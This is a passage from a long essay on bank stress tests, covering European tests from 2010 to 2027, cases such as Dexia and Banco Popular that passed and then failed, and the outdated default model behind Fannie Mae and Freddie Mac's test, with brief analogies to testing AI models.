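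Two more familiar explanations had less support. Banks that received larger increases in capital guidance after the test did not reduce their risk more than others, and banks whose results the authorities published did not reduce it more than those whose results stayed confidential. The 2016 test had no pass mark, and its results were only one input to the capital guidance, so these findings are weak evidence about a test like CCAR, in which the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payouts to shareholders.

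The estimate calls for caution, partly because the tested banks were much larger than the untested ones, with average assets of €287bn against €8.8bn. When Kok and colleagues dropped the largest tested banks and the smallest untested ones, the estimate stayed between 3.0 and 5.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant when only the 15 smallest tested banks remained. A bank can also reduce its reported risk weights without reducing its risk, especially if it calculates the weights with its own models. The result held for loans whose weights are set by standard rules, and an outside estimate of the banks' chance of default also fell, but the researchers found no significant change in the share of bad loans or in leverage. Two of the four researchers worked at the ECB, which did the questioning, and the data are confidential.

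In the version they published in 2023, Kok and colleagues added that scrutiny reduced risk only at banks that already had a strong risk management culture. This may limit the value of scrutiny at the banks where supervisors need it most. The finding also fits the contrast between Citigroup and Santander, though two banks are too few to prove it.

The researchers acknowledge that the effect, even if real, doesn't show that the test measured the banks' risk correctly. A bank that has to defend its projections for months may learn something and become more careful even if the final ratio is wrong. There are therefore two separate reasons to run an imperfect test on a bank or an AI model: to learn whether it is safe, and to make the people responsible for it explain themselves to someone who can check what they say.

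### A test with no capital ratio at all

The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test is closer to an AI capability test because it produced no capital ratio. Supervisors asked 109 large banks how they would recover from a successful cyberattack. Each bank completed a 395-item questionnaire, and supervisors examined 28 more closely, which included having them restore critical systems from backups in a live exercise. The ECB promised that the results would not directly affect capital guidance, and it published no bank's results.

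Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplining Digital Risk*, studied what banks spent on cybersecurity before and after the ECB first announced the test, in March 2023. They used each bank's characteristics to predict its spending in 2020 and 2021, and labelled the half that spent least relative to the prediction as laggards. After the announcement, spending rose by about 45% on average, and by 81% more at the laggards than at the other banks. The increase was concentrated among the laggards that supervisors followed up intensively. Laggards that received little attention showed no statistically significant change.

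The 45% finding is weaker because every bank took the test, so there was no untested group to show what would have happened without it. The difference between laggards and other banks is more convincing because the two groups' spending had not been diverging before the announcement. But supervisors chose where to follow up, so the banks they pressed hardest may have differed in other ways. The higher spending also may not have made the banks more secure.

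Banks also still faced the threat of a penalty. The findings fed into the ECB's annual assessment of each bank, which can lead to a higher capital requirement, although the test could not raise the requirement by itself.

### Risk managers and what they cost

American banks responded to the tests partly by hiring risk management staff. Demand for these staff rose nearly 600% between 2010 and 2019, according to American Banker's *Risk management labor costs weigh on stress-tested banks*, which reports on research later published as *Bank stress testing, human capital investment and risk management* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2025). Banks sought highly skilled staff before a test and again after doing badly in one. This timing is better evidence of a link to the tests than the overall rise, because banks that had lost heavily in the crisis had other reasons to want risk managers.

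Schneider and colleagues found that after the hiring, banks had lower systematic risk, meaning that their fortunes moved less with the market as a whole. The banks were also less profitable. The researchers linked heavier investment in these staff to a higher chance that a bank's return on assets would fall by 0.2 percentage points, a large drop for an industry that typically earns about 1%. They suggest that large banks had underinvested in risk management because they expected the government to rescue them. If so, part of the lost profit had come from risk that taxpayers were carrying.

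Other American studies reach different conclusions about how the tests affect risk. According to a review by Kok and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Pierret and Steri found that higher capital requirements alone encouraged banks to take more risk, and that supervisory scrutiny counteracted this. Acharya, Berger and Roman also found that tested banks became more careful, but attributed the change to the added capital. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found no evidence that banks changed their portfolios after the Fed published results.

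### What borrowers paid

A stress test makes some loans more expensive for a bank to hold. Suppose a $100 loan to a small firm would lose $10 in the Fed's scenario, and a $100 loan to a large, safe company would lose $2. To keep the same projected capital ratio, the bank needs $8 more equity behind the small firm's loan. If equity costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than deposits, that adds 48 cents a year, or about half a percentage point on the firm's interest rate, and the bank may decide not to make the loan.

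Acharya and colleagues report that tested American banks charged higher rates relative to their own funding costs and lent less, especially to riskier borrowers. Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to risky borrowers and raised interest rates on small loans. Calem, Correa and Lee (2020) found that the tests reduced the supply of mortgages.

Whether this counts as harm is partly a matter of judgment. Supervisors wanted banks to make fewer loans that would go bad in a recession, but they could not ensure that banks refused only those loans. A sound small business may have paid more to borrow because the Fed's model put it in a risky category. But a borrower turned away by a tested bank may find a smaller bank or another untested lender. That reduces the harm to borrowers, but it also moves some of the risk out of supervisors' view.

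### The pandemic as a partial check

In 2020 large American banks faced a real shock on the scale of a stress scenario, and none failed. The Fed's scenarios assume that unemployment peaks at 10% or more, and American unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020.

The pandemic gives the tests less support than it seems to, because governments helped households and businesses, and many borrowers who would have defaulted kept paying. Central banks also rescued the financial markets. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), says core markets stabilized only after rapid and massive intervention, and that banks would otherwise have had more trouble with their funding and perhaps their solvency. The extra capital probably helped keep lenders and depositors calm, but the pandemic didn't show how much of it the banks would have needed without support.

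Supervisors were not willing to rely on past stress test results. The Bank of England and other major central banks restricted dividends and other payouts in 2020, although many stress tests assume that banks under pressure will cut these without being ordered to. Aikman takes the restrictions as a sign that officials did not believe the assumption. Officials may also simply have wanted a precaution with little downside when nobody knew how long the pandemic would last.

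In October 2020 the International Monetary Fund, which doesn't supervise the banks, ran its own test and found that capital ratios would fall below 8% at about 30% of the world's most systemically important banks. Aikman cites this as evidence that outside testers get less comforting results. But 8% is well above the 4.5% legal minimum, so many of these banks might have passed an American test with the same ratios.

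### Whether the tests still find anything

Aikman made these remarks in a 2026 Systemic Risk Centre forum on the future of stress tests. The forum's editors opened by suggesting that the benefits of repeating the current tests "seem to be declining". Aikman goes further and argues that the tests now serve more to reassure people than to discover weaknesses.

Aikman's main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test. Its scenario began with world economic growth falling to about seven standard deviations below its historical average. British banks' combined capital ratio fell by only five to six percentage points, and no major bank fell below its required level. But an estimate based on share prices, which he accepts is imperfect, suggested the same banks would be £50bn to £60bn short of capital after a severe fall in world stock markets.

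Aikman gives two explanations for such mild results. The first is that the models leave out much of what makes a crisis dangerous. They usually assume that funding markets keep working, that no large foreign bank collapses in a disorderly way, and that banks know from the start how long the downturn will last. The second is that the authorities running the tests also supervise the banks, so a bad result would raise questions about their own past work. He thinks they have too little reason to ask whether a good result is plausible, though he doesn't accuse them of rigging the tests.

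One defense of gentle models is that supervisors make up for them by choosing extreme scenarios. Aikman replies that this turns the exercise into a search for settings that give an acceptable answer. He would prefer to start with a bank's failure and work backwards to what could cause it, a method called reverse stress testing.

Schuermann would keep tests that set capital requirements but design them better. His most important change is to use three to five scenarios and average the two worst results for each bank. He would offset the extra work by simplifying the models, since he thinks their current complexity gives a false sense of precision.

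Eric Schaanning, a bank risk officer who joined the exchange for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) in July, gives figures that support him. In a 2023 ECB analysis of 102 banks, falling interest rates would have reduced the interest income of 88, while rising rates would have reduced the economic value of 76. A single scenario can move rates in only one direction, so it will always understate the risk to many banks on one measure or the other.

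Schaanning also offers a third explanation for the comforting results. A model fitted only to data from recent years, which include no crisis, may badly underestimate the losses in one. Annual loan losses in the Nordic banking crises around 1990 peaked at about 6% to 7.5% of all lending, while over the last decade most banks there have lost a small fraction of 1% a year. Schuermann's extra scenarios would not fix this, because the same model would calculate the losses in each of them.

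Aikman makes the stronger argument about the value of a pass. Investors learn little from a result that almost never changes and comes from models that leave out the worst features of a crisis. But his argument does not undermine the evidence that the tests changed banks' behavior, because that change came from the preparation and the questioning. In his article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), Pedro Duarte Neves, one of the forum's editors, cites a 2025 Basel Committee paper that also finds the greatest reduction in risk where supervisors scrutinize banks closely.

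That benefit could fade if everyone comes to expect banks to pass. Banks would have less reason to prepare carefully, and Aikman warns that repeated reassurance may lead them to take more risk. In 2019 Feldberg and Metrick recommended that stress tests outside a crisis focus on risk management and avoid forcing individual banks to change their capital quickly. In 2020 the Fed gave up its power to reject capital plans over poor risk management, and tied each bank's capital requirement more closely to its test result.

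## European banks that passed and then failed

Several European banks passed a supervisory stress test and then needed a rescue, one of them less than three months later. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a group of national supervisors, coordinated the EU-wide stress test in 2010. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS and has coordinated the test since 2011.

| Bank | Test | Projected ratio in the adverse scenario | Pass mark | What followed |
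|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | July 2010 | 6.5% | 6% | Irish rescue, November 2010 |
| Bank of Ireland | July 2010 | 7.1% | 6% | Irish rescue, November 2010 |
| Dexia | July 2011 | 10.4% | 5% | Break-up, October 2011 |
| Bank of Cyprus | July 2011 | 6.2% | 5% | Cypriot crisis, March 2013 |
| Marfin Popular | July 2011 | 5.3% | 5% | Cypriot crisis, March 2013 |
| Banco Popular | July 2016 | 7.0% | None | Sold for €1, June 2017 |

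The ratios in the table are not fully comparable because supervisors used Tier 1 capital in 2010, the narrower Core Tier 1 in 2011 and common equity in 2016.

A bank can pass a stress test and then fail because the test used wrong data or because it left out a risk. Suppose a bank reports a capital ratio of 10%, but its true ratio is 6% because it hasn't admitted how many of its loans have gone bad. A test that starts from 10% will produce a wrong capital forecast. Even if the 10% and the forecast are both right, the bank may fail if its lenders panic and demand their money back, a risk that a test of capital alone doesn't cover. The difference matters for AI tests too, because better measurement can correct a wrong forecast but can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for.

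### Ireland and the 2010 test

CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) covers 91 banks with 65% of the EU's banking assets. National supervisors reviewed the banks' own projections for 2010 and 2011, and CEBS compared them across countries. The banks' combined Tier 1 ratio was projected to fall only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Seven banks fell below 6%, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5bn. A year earlier, American supervisors had found a combined shortfall of $75bn at ten of 19 companies.

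No major bank failed the test. The journalist Colin Barr (2010) reported in *Europe's banks score an A on stress tests* that five of the seven banks that failed were Spanish and that one, Germany's Hypo Real Estate, already belonged to the state. Government rescue money also strengthened the banks that passed, making up about 1.2 points of the combined ratio.

The scenario was mild. In it, the euro area's economy shrank by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011, whereas the EU's economy had actually shrunk by 4.2% in 2009 alone.

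The test was also lenient on government debt, which investors feared most after Greece's rescue that spring. It assumed a loss of 23% on five-year Greek bonds, 14% on Portuguese, 12.3% on Spanish and 4.7% on German ones, as interest.co.nz reported. But banks applied these losses only to bonds in their trading books, which they held for short-term dealing. Bonds they planned to keep until repayment stayed at full value.

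Suppose a bank has €8bn of capital, €100bn of risk-weighted assets and €5bn of Greek bonds, €1bn of them in the trading book. Under the test's rule, the bank loses 23% of only that €1bn, and its capital ratio falls from 8% to about 7.8%. If Greece repays only half of what it owes, the bank loses €2.5bn and its ratio falls to 5.5%. European governments were insisting at the time that no euro member would default, so supervisors would have contradicted them by testing for a default.

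Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By late November they were waiting for money from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). Their main problem was bad property loans in Ireland, not Greek bonds, and it worsened as depositors and lenders withdrew their money. CEBS had said that it did not test liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand.

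The withdrawals were therefore outside the test, but the capital forecast was also wrong. The EBA's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* gives Allied Irish Banks a Core Tier 1 ratio of 3.7% at the end of 2010. The bank thus seems to have ended 2010 weaker than the earlier test had projected for the end of 2011 in a recession, although the comparison is rough because the earlier projection used Tier 1, which includes some capital that Core Tier 1 leaves out. In the 2011 test, the bank's ratio stayed at 10.0% with the capital it had received or been promised early that year, and would have fallen to −2.8% without it.

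The 2010 exercise did give investors some information that remained useful after the passes had lost their credibility, because banks had to publish their holdings of government debt. An analyst quoted by the Mail & Guardian used the figures to work out that British banks' exposure to Ireland was largely to companies rather than to the Irish state.

### Dexia and Cyprus in the 2011 test

The EBA tried to be stricter, setting the pass mark at a Core Tier 1 capital ratio of 5%. Eight of 90 banks fell below it, with a combined shortfall of €2.5bn. Colin Barr (2011) reported in *8 banks fail Europe's stress test* that another 16 passed with less than 6%.

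Dexia, a Belgian and French bank that lent heavily to local governments, passed comfortably. Its capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the test, and only 11 banks finished with a higher ratio. But Dexia relied partly on short-term borrowing, which it had to keep renewing, to fund its long-term loans and bond holdings. As fears about European government debt spread that summer, lenders stopped renewing it. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break up the bank and guarantee much of its borrowing.

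High capital gives limited protection against this kind of failure. A bank might have €100bn of long-term assets, €10bn of capital and €40bn of borrowing that comes due every three months. If lenders refuse to renew a quarter of the borrowing, the bank must find €10bn within weeks. It may have to sell bonds for less than their stated value, which would reduce its capital.

European tests largely leave out this chain of events because they assume a static balance sheet, in which a similar loan or debt replaces each one that comes due. The European Court of Auditors' 2019 audit, *EU-wide stress tests for banks*, points out that a bank in trouble would probably lose funding, and that this assumption prevents banks from showing that loss in their projections.

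It is a weak defense of how officials used the results to point out that the test was never presented as a way to predict a run on Dexia. According to Colin Barr, they published the 2010 results partly to restore confidence in the markets where banks borrow. Lenders in those markets want to know whether a bank will be able to repay them in three months, and neither test measured that.

The Cypriot cases are closer to being errors in forecasting capital. Bank of Cyprus passed with a projected capital ratio of 6.2%. Marfin Popular passed with 5.3%, but would have had 3.6% without capital that it raised or firmly committed to raise in early 2011. Both held many Greek government bonds and had lent heavily in Greece. In 2012 Greece restructured its debt, and private holders gave up more than half of their bonds' face value. In March 2013, Cyprus closed Marfin Popular, by then called Cyprus Popular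 Bank, and converted part of Bank of Cyprus's large deposits into shares.

A loss on government bonds reduces capital directly, so the EBA could have included it in a test of capital. The 2011 scenario assumed that some government bonds would fall further in price, but it did not include a default. Colin Barr noted when the results came out that investors had spent the previous 18 months worrying about one. A default scenario might not have revealed the Cypriot banks' full capital shortfall, because some of their losses came from Greece's long depression and from events after 2012, when the test's horizon ended. But Marfin Popular would probably have failed it, since the bank passed the actual test by only 0.3 percentage points.

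### National supervisors and their own banks

The EBA's results page, *EU-wide stress testing 2011*, states that each bank and its national supervisor are primarily responsible for the accuracy of the figures, and that the EBA bears no responsibility for errors.

National supervisors had reasons to be lenient. They had approved the banks' earlier accounts, and their own governments would probably have to pay for any shortfall. EU leaders promised in July 2011 to support banks that could not raise capital privately, but they had no common fund like the US Treasury's in 2009. A government with weak finances could make investors more nervous by admitting that its banks needed money.

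Five of the eight banks that failed the 2011 European stress test were Spanish. The Bank of Spain said that Spanish banks did not need to raise more capital because they had general reserves against losses and had issued bonds that would convert into shares in a crisis. The Spanish group BFA-Bankia passed the test with a capital ratio of 5.4%, and Spain nationalized it in May 2012.

Several European banks that passed in 2010 or 2011 soon needed far more capital than their test had required from all banks combined. This supports Judge's point that a supervisor without rescue money will find it hard to publish bad news. The small shortfalls reported in those years don't prove that supervisors were lenient, because European banks differed from American ones and some had already received public money.

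### Repairs to the test

After 2011, European authorities published more data on each bank, checked the value of banks' assets and gave the ECB responsibility for the euro area's largest banks. In 2016, they stopped announcing whether banks had passed or failed the test.

The check on assets addressed the most basic weakness, which was that a stress test could start from wrong figures. If a bank with €100bn of risk-weighted assets overstates its capital by €2bn, its projected capital ratio will be about 2 percentage points too high, however good the models are. Before the ECB took over as supervisor in November 2014, it carried out an asset quality review of 130 banks. Examiners checked samples of loan files to see whether borrowers were paying, what the collateral was worth and whether the bank had set aside enough for losses. The banks' stress tests then started from the corrected figures.

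The review lowered the stated value of the banks' assets by €48bn. Together, the review and the stress test found that 25 banks were short of a total of €25bn in capital at the end of 2013, about ten times the shortfall found in 2011. Twelve of the 25 had already covered their shortfalls by raising capital during 2014. Danièle Nouy, who then headed the ECB's supervisory board, said the combined exercise had substantially improved its knowledge of the banks' real condition.

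The ECB's new role also gave national supervisors a smaller part in the checking. In 2016 the ECB directly supervised 37 of the 51 banks in the test, according to Spain's central bank (Banco de España, 2016). Kok and colleagues linked lower risk to the months of questions the ECB asked in that year's test.

Dropping the pass mark removed a misleading distinction between banks just above and just below it, since a bank projected at 5.1% is hardly safer than one projected at 4.9%. But it also made the published results harder to use, because a reader who sees a projected ratio of 7% can't tell whether this is enough without knowing how much capital that bank must hold.

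The European Court of Auditors checked a sample of eight banks in the 2016 test and found that all eight would have fallen below their minimum requirements in the adverse scenario. The EBA did not mention this in its report on the results.

### Banco Popular, 2016 and 2017

Banco Popular, a large Spanish lender with many bad property loans, took the test after these repairs. The EBA's *2016 EU-wide Stress Test* shows its capital ratio falling from 13.1% at the end of 2015 to 7.0% at the end of 2018 in the adverse scenario. Part of the fall came from stricter capital rules that were due to take full effect during the period. Under the full rules, its ratio started at 10.2% and fell to 6.6%.

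Popular raised €2.5bn of new capital in June 2016 in view of the test's results, according to a European Parliament briefing (2017). The test therefore seems to have done some good before it was published. The published ratios excluded this money because they started from the bank's position at the end of 2015. Adding it to the bank's projected €5.3bn of capital, with risk-weighted assets of €75.6bn, would raise the ratio from 7.0% to about 10.3%.

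The extra capital was not enough. In February 2017 Popular disclosed €5.7bn of extraordinary provisions (money set aside for expected losses) and a loss of nearly €3.5bn for 2016. In April it announced that internal audits might have a significant effect on its accounts and that its chief executive would leave after less than a year in the job. The ECB (2017) recorded another wave of deposit withdrawals after this announcement, and several rating agencies downgraded the bank.

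On 6 June 2017 the ECB determined that Popular would soon be unable to pay its debts. The next day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the euro area, sold it to Santander for €1 (SRB, 2017), and shareholders lost their entire investment.

Nouy (2017) defended the stress test in a letter to members of the European Parliament. Popular had the worst result in Spain and the third worst of all the banks tested, and the ECB had taken this into account when it set the bank's capital requirement. Nouy said the test was not meant to anticipate a run on a single bank or to estimate a bank's value after it failed. The ECB also said that it declared Popular failing because the bank lacked cash, and that the evidence on its capital was not sufficient for that decision.

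Nouy's defense is right about the ranking. Anyone who used the results to identify the weakest banks would have found Popular near the bottom, whereas the 2011 test did not rank Dexia among the weakest.

But the loss forecast was still poor. In the adverse scenario, Popular would lose €1.4bn over three years. It actually lost about two and a half times as much in 2016 alone, without the recession the scenario assumed. The bank had probably been slow to recognize losses on loans and property it already owned, so the test started from values that were too high. A provisional valuation for the authorities, cited by Spain's resolution authority FROB, put the bank's worth at between −€2bn and −€8.2bn. Such valuations assume that a bank is failing, so the figures can't be compared directly with its stated capital, but they add to the doubts about its assets.

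Popular therefore failed for both reasons. It closed because depositors withdrew their money, which the test did not cover, but they did so because they were frightened by its bad assets, which the test did cover. The ECB's close check of asset values in 2014 did not guarantee accurate values two years later.

### What the auditors criticized and how the EBA replied

In a July 2019 audit, the European Court of Auditors focused on the 2018 stress test and found problems with the scenario, the choice of banks, the checking and the published results.

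The EBA had called its 2018 test the most severe so far because the scenario left the economy 8.3% below the baseline forecast. The auditors objected that this gap is a poor measure of how deep the recession is. If an economy grows by 6% in the baseline and shrinks by 2% in the scenario, the gap is about 8 points, but the recession is only 2% deep. Measured by the fall in output, the scenario was milder than the financial crisis and its aftermath for 23 of the 28 EU countries. Unemployment in Greece, Spain and Cyprus fell even in the adverse scenario.

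Some national authorities had argued for a gentler scenario for their own economies. Late in the process, the EBA asked that the scenario show every country's economy shrinking at least slightly over the three years, which made it harsher for 11 countries. Poland's economy still shrank by only 0.2% in the scenario, and its banks had by far the smallest capital losses. The auditors warned that readers could mistake such results for a sign that the banks were strong.

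In its reply, printed with the audit, the EBA said that the shocks differed between countries because of the risks the scenario covered. Sweden, for example, had a large shock because its house prices looked vulnerable. The EBA also said that only a scenario identical to the 2008 crisis could show whether banks would survive that crisis again. This is true but doesn't answer the main complaint, that the countries hit hardest in the last crisis often got milder shocks.

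The number of banks in the test had fallen from 90 in 2011 to 48. None came from the five countries where about 10% or more of loans were bad, which included Greece, Cyprus and Portugal. The EBA had also left out several large banks, including some that were restructuring after state aid. Capital gaps later appeared at some of the excluded banks. The EBA replied that testing only banks already known to be weak could miss hidden problems elsewhere, and that choosing banks by size avoids this. It also noted that the ECB had separately tested most of the banks from those five countries. Outsiders learned less from that exercise because the ECB published only combined results, except for Greek banks.

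The auditors were most critical of how banks' figures were checked. The EBA had about seven full-time staff for the 2018 test and relied on the ECB and national authorities to verify the figures. Its manual for checking them was not binding, and it never used its legal powers to request special reviews and join inspections. Its own automated checks looked for arithmetic errors, breaches of the method's limits and implausible figures. The check for implausible figures looked for banks whose results stood out from the rest, so it was likely to miss a weak bank whose results looked normal.

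The EBA's governing board, made up mainly of national supervisors, had to approve the method and any exceptions. In 2016 it let one large bank depart from the method in a way that improved the bank's result, despite concerns from the EBA's staff. No rule prevented a supervisor with a conflict of interest from voting. The board also rejected a staff proposal to publish each bank's capital requirement beside its result.

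The EBA answered that it had neither the legal duty nor the staff to check every bank. A single on-site inspection can take more than 50 person-weeks, so seven people could not have done many. The EBA accepted the recommendation to take more control of the test, provided it got more money and staff.

The auditors also noted that capital gaps had appeared at a few banks soon after a test, in normal economic conditions. The EBA replied that a test that doesn't pass or fail banks is meant to identify weaker banks that need closer supervision, not to predict which will fail. It said that the bank the auditors seemed to mean had one of the largest falls in capital in the test, which fits Popular. The EBA also denied that it certified banks as healthy, although it had concluded in 2016 that the EU banking system was resilient, and some national authorities made similar claims in 2018.

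### The test since 2025, and why Europe kept it

The 2025 test covered 64 banks. In its adverse scenario they lost €547bn, and their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. Supervisors also took over some of the calculation, projecting banks' net interest income centrally and setting parameters for fee income, as the EBA had announced. This partly addresses the auditors' recommendation that supervisors add their own calculations to those of the banks.

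The next test is due in 2027. According to the EBA (2026), it will cover 63 banks with 75% of the EU's banking assets and require 55% less data than the 2025 test, mostly because supervisors will reuse figures that banks already report. Banks will still produce most of the projections. A new section will estimate losses from climate change, but these estimates will not affect the main results. The draft method, the EBA's *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026), still assumes a static balance sheet, so the main test will still reveal little about a bank like Dexia.

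Authorities have begun to cover some of the gaps with other exercises. The ECB ran a separate liquidity test in 2019. In 2026 it had 110 banks run the kind of reverse stress test that Aikman recommends, in which they looked for political shocks that could cause a serious loss. *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026), from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, reports that most banks came up with meaningful scenarios based on their own weaknesses.

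When the audit came out, the EBA (2019) defended the EU-wide test by saying it had strengthened banks' capital, restored confidence and made their risks easier to see. The claim about confidence is hard to accept for the 2010 and 2011 tests, because bank failures soon discredited their results.

The claim that the tests led banks to raise capital is more plausible. Twelve more banks would have failed the 2011 test without the capital they raised or secured in the first four months of that year. But three of the twelve were Irish banks that needed the money anyway as part of their country's rescue, and four were Spanish banks facing stricter national rules. Popular's 2016 share sale is a clearer example of a bank raising capital because of a stress test, though the sale did not save the bank.

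The claim about transparency has the best support, because the auditors found that the EBA published more data on individual banks than any other authority running such tests. Investors can use these data to run their own tests with harsher assumptions, including a government default. Such tests are still useful, since the EBA's *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026) again lists a fall in the value of government debt among the main risks to European banks.

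Nouy, one of the people in charge of the test, said in 2018 that it was very expensive for supervisors and produced too few new insights. The auditors still recommended improving the test rather than ending it, and the EBA has since made it cheaper. Without the test, Europe would lose its main set of comparable, public figures on how its largest banks would fare in the same recession.

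## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: passing a test whose model was out of date

Most of the European failures came from wrong starting figures or from risks that the tests left out. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, failed because of losses on home loans, which their regulator's stress test was designed to measure. They passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008, about two months after the last of those quarters, the government took over both companies, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5bn into them.

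*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), is the main study of the case. They ran the same kind of loans through the regulator's model and through better ones, which shows how much a pass can depend on the model alone.

### How the test worked

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for an annual fee of roughly 0.2% of the loan. Either way, they bear the loss if the borrower defaults. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2tn of American home loans.

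A 1992 law created a regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and set two capital requirements. One was a flat minimum of 2.5% of the assets the companies owned plus 0.45% of the loans they only guaranteed. The other was the amount of capital each company would need to survive ten bad years in a stress test.

OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which came into force in 2002. Each quarter it entered the companies' current loans into a statistical model. The model used facts such as a loan's age, the borrower's down payment and regional house prices to project how many borrowers would default in each of the next 40 quarters. OFHEO subtracted the resulting losses from the fees the companies would earn, and any shortfall was the capital they needed. It then added 30% to cover bad management and operational failures.

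Many economists admired the test. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

The test never forced either company to hold more capital. Between 2003 and 2007, its capital requirement for Freddie Mac was less than 2% of the company's assets, while the flat minimum was 3% to 4.5%. The flat minimum therefore worked like the 2.5% floor in today's American test, but it was far too low for the losses that followed.

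### What the old default model missed

OFHEO estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it. To check the model, Frame and colleagues gave it the true path of house prices and interest rates, so a mild scenario could not explain any errors. The model still put the two-year default rate at about 0.5% in 2007 and 2008. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

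One reason is that small down payments had become much more dangerous. In the data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, it was 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data. This cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. A third version added local unemployment, county house prices, borrowers' credit scores and whether the lender had documented their income. Unemployment and county house prices helped most, while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

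Finally, they ran all three versions through OFHEO's own ten-year scenario. The table shows the capital each version would have required for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, as a share of the loans.

| Model | First projects a net loss | First exceeds the 0.45% minimum | Capital needed at the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
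| Re-estimated, with added variables | Third quarter of 2006 | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% |

In the same scenario, $100bn of identical mortgages required $0.5bn of capital under the original model and $3.7bn under the best one. Until early 2008, the original model implied that the companies needed no capital for these loans because their fees would more than cover the losses.

The exact figures are uncertain. Frame and colleagues used a commercial database because they did not have the companies' own loan records. They covered only one type of mortgage, though it made up about three-quarters of the business, and they chose the extra variables with hindsight. Re-estimating the model needed no hindsight, but it would have given the warning only nine months earlier, when house prices were already falling.

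### House prices and new loans

The law required OFHEO to base its scenario on the worst regional losses on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed that house prices would move as they had in Texas and neighbouring states over the following decade. Prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in this scenario, compared with 18% nationally in the real crash.

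The timing of the fall may have mattered more than its size. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose about 2% over the first ten quarters before they fell. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a mortgage. Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a $200,000 home and loses her job in the second year. She can sell the home and repay the loan if it is now worth $204,000, but if it is worth $178,000 she can't, and the guarantor takes a loss.

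Frame and colleagues don't fault OFHEO much for underestimating the fall in house prices, because the national crash had no precedent in the data and credit rating agencies missed it too. They also argue that a scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it saved. When they replaced OFHEO's house price path with the actual one, the original model's capital requirement exceeded the flat minimum in late 2007 instead of the third quarter of 2008. The best model's requirement exceeded it in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

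Even the best model gave no warning before 2006, because the test assumed that the companies would do no new business and so counted only the loans they already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, near the peak of house prices, so a test in 2005 could not include them. Taken literally, the improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues don't find plausible.

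OFHEO had a reason for leaving new loans out. The GAO advised it in 2002 that any assumption about future business would be "inherently speculative". The static balance sheet used in the European tests would have kept the companies at their full size, but it would still have missed the extra risk of lending at the top of the market.

### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to describe the test precisely enough for anyone with the data to reproduce it. OFHEO therefore published every equation and estimated number in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To change them, it would have had to propose the change, take public comments, get clearance from other agencies and publish the rule again.

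OFHEO would also have had to confront two companies with powerful political allies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4m on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 required its director to be replaced before it could receive the money. The investigation was justified, since the corrected accounts showed that Fannie Mae had fallen short of even the flat minimum in 2002 and 2003.

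Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the test in full turned it into a compliance exercise. Fannie and Freddie could calculate their requirement themselves, and investors expected the government to rescue them anyway, so the companies had little reason to invest in managing risk. The researchers don't measure this effect, but it fits the evidence from later bank tests, where the gains came largely from supervisors questioning banks' own projections. OFHEO used a fixed formula, so it had little to question. Both parts of the usual defense, more capital and better risk management, therefore seem to fail here.

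### The Federal Reserve's models and $115bn of capital

The Federal Reserve avoids OFHEO's mistake by refining its models every year, but each revision alone can change banks' results. In October 2025 the Fed proposed a large set of revisions, together with the rule under which it now publishes its models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the package in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) and gave figures for its effect.

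Barr looked at the new models for credit losses, market losses and operational losses (from events such as fraud and lawsuits). If the Fed had used them in its 2024 or 2025 test, with the same banks and scenarios, projected capital ratios would have been about 1 percentage point higher, or roughly $115bn. For comparison, the banks' combined ratio fell by 1.8 points in the 2025 test. Required capital would have dropped by less than $115bn, though, because some banks' buffers are already at the 2.5% floor.

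One revision removed regional differences from projected mortgage losses. If a lender has made an $80 loan on a $100 home and prices fall by 30% everywhere, the home is worth $70 and the lender can lose $10. If prices instead fall by 45% in half the country and 15% in the other half, the lender can lose $25 on a loan in the first half and nothing on one in the second, an average of $12.50. The average price fall is 30% in both cases, but a model that ignores regions will miss a fifth of the loss in the second case.

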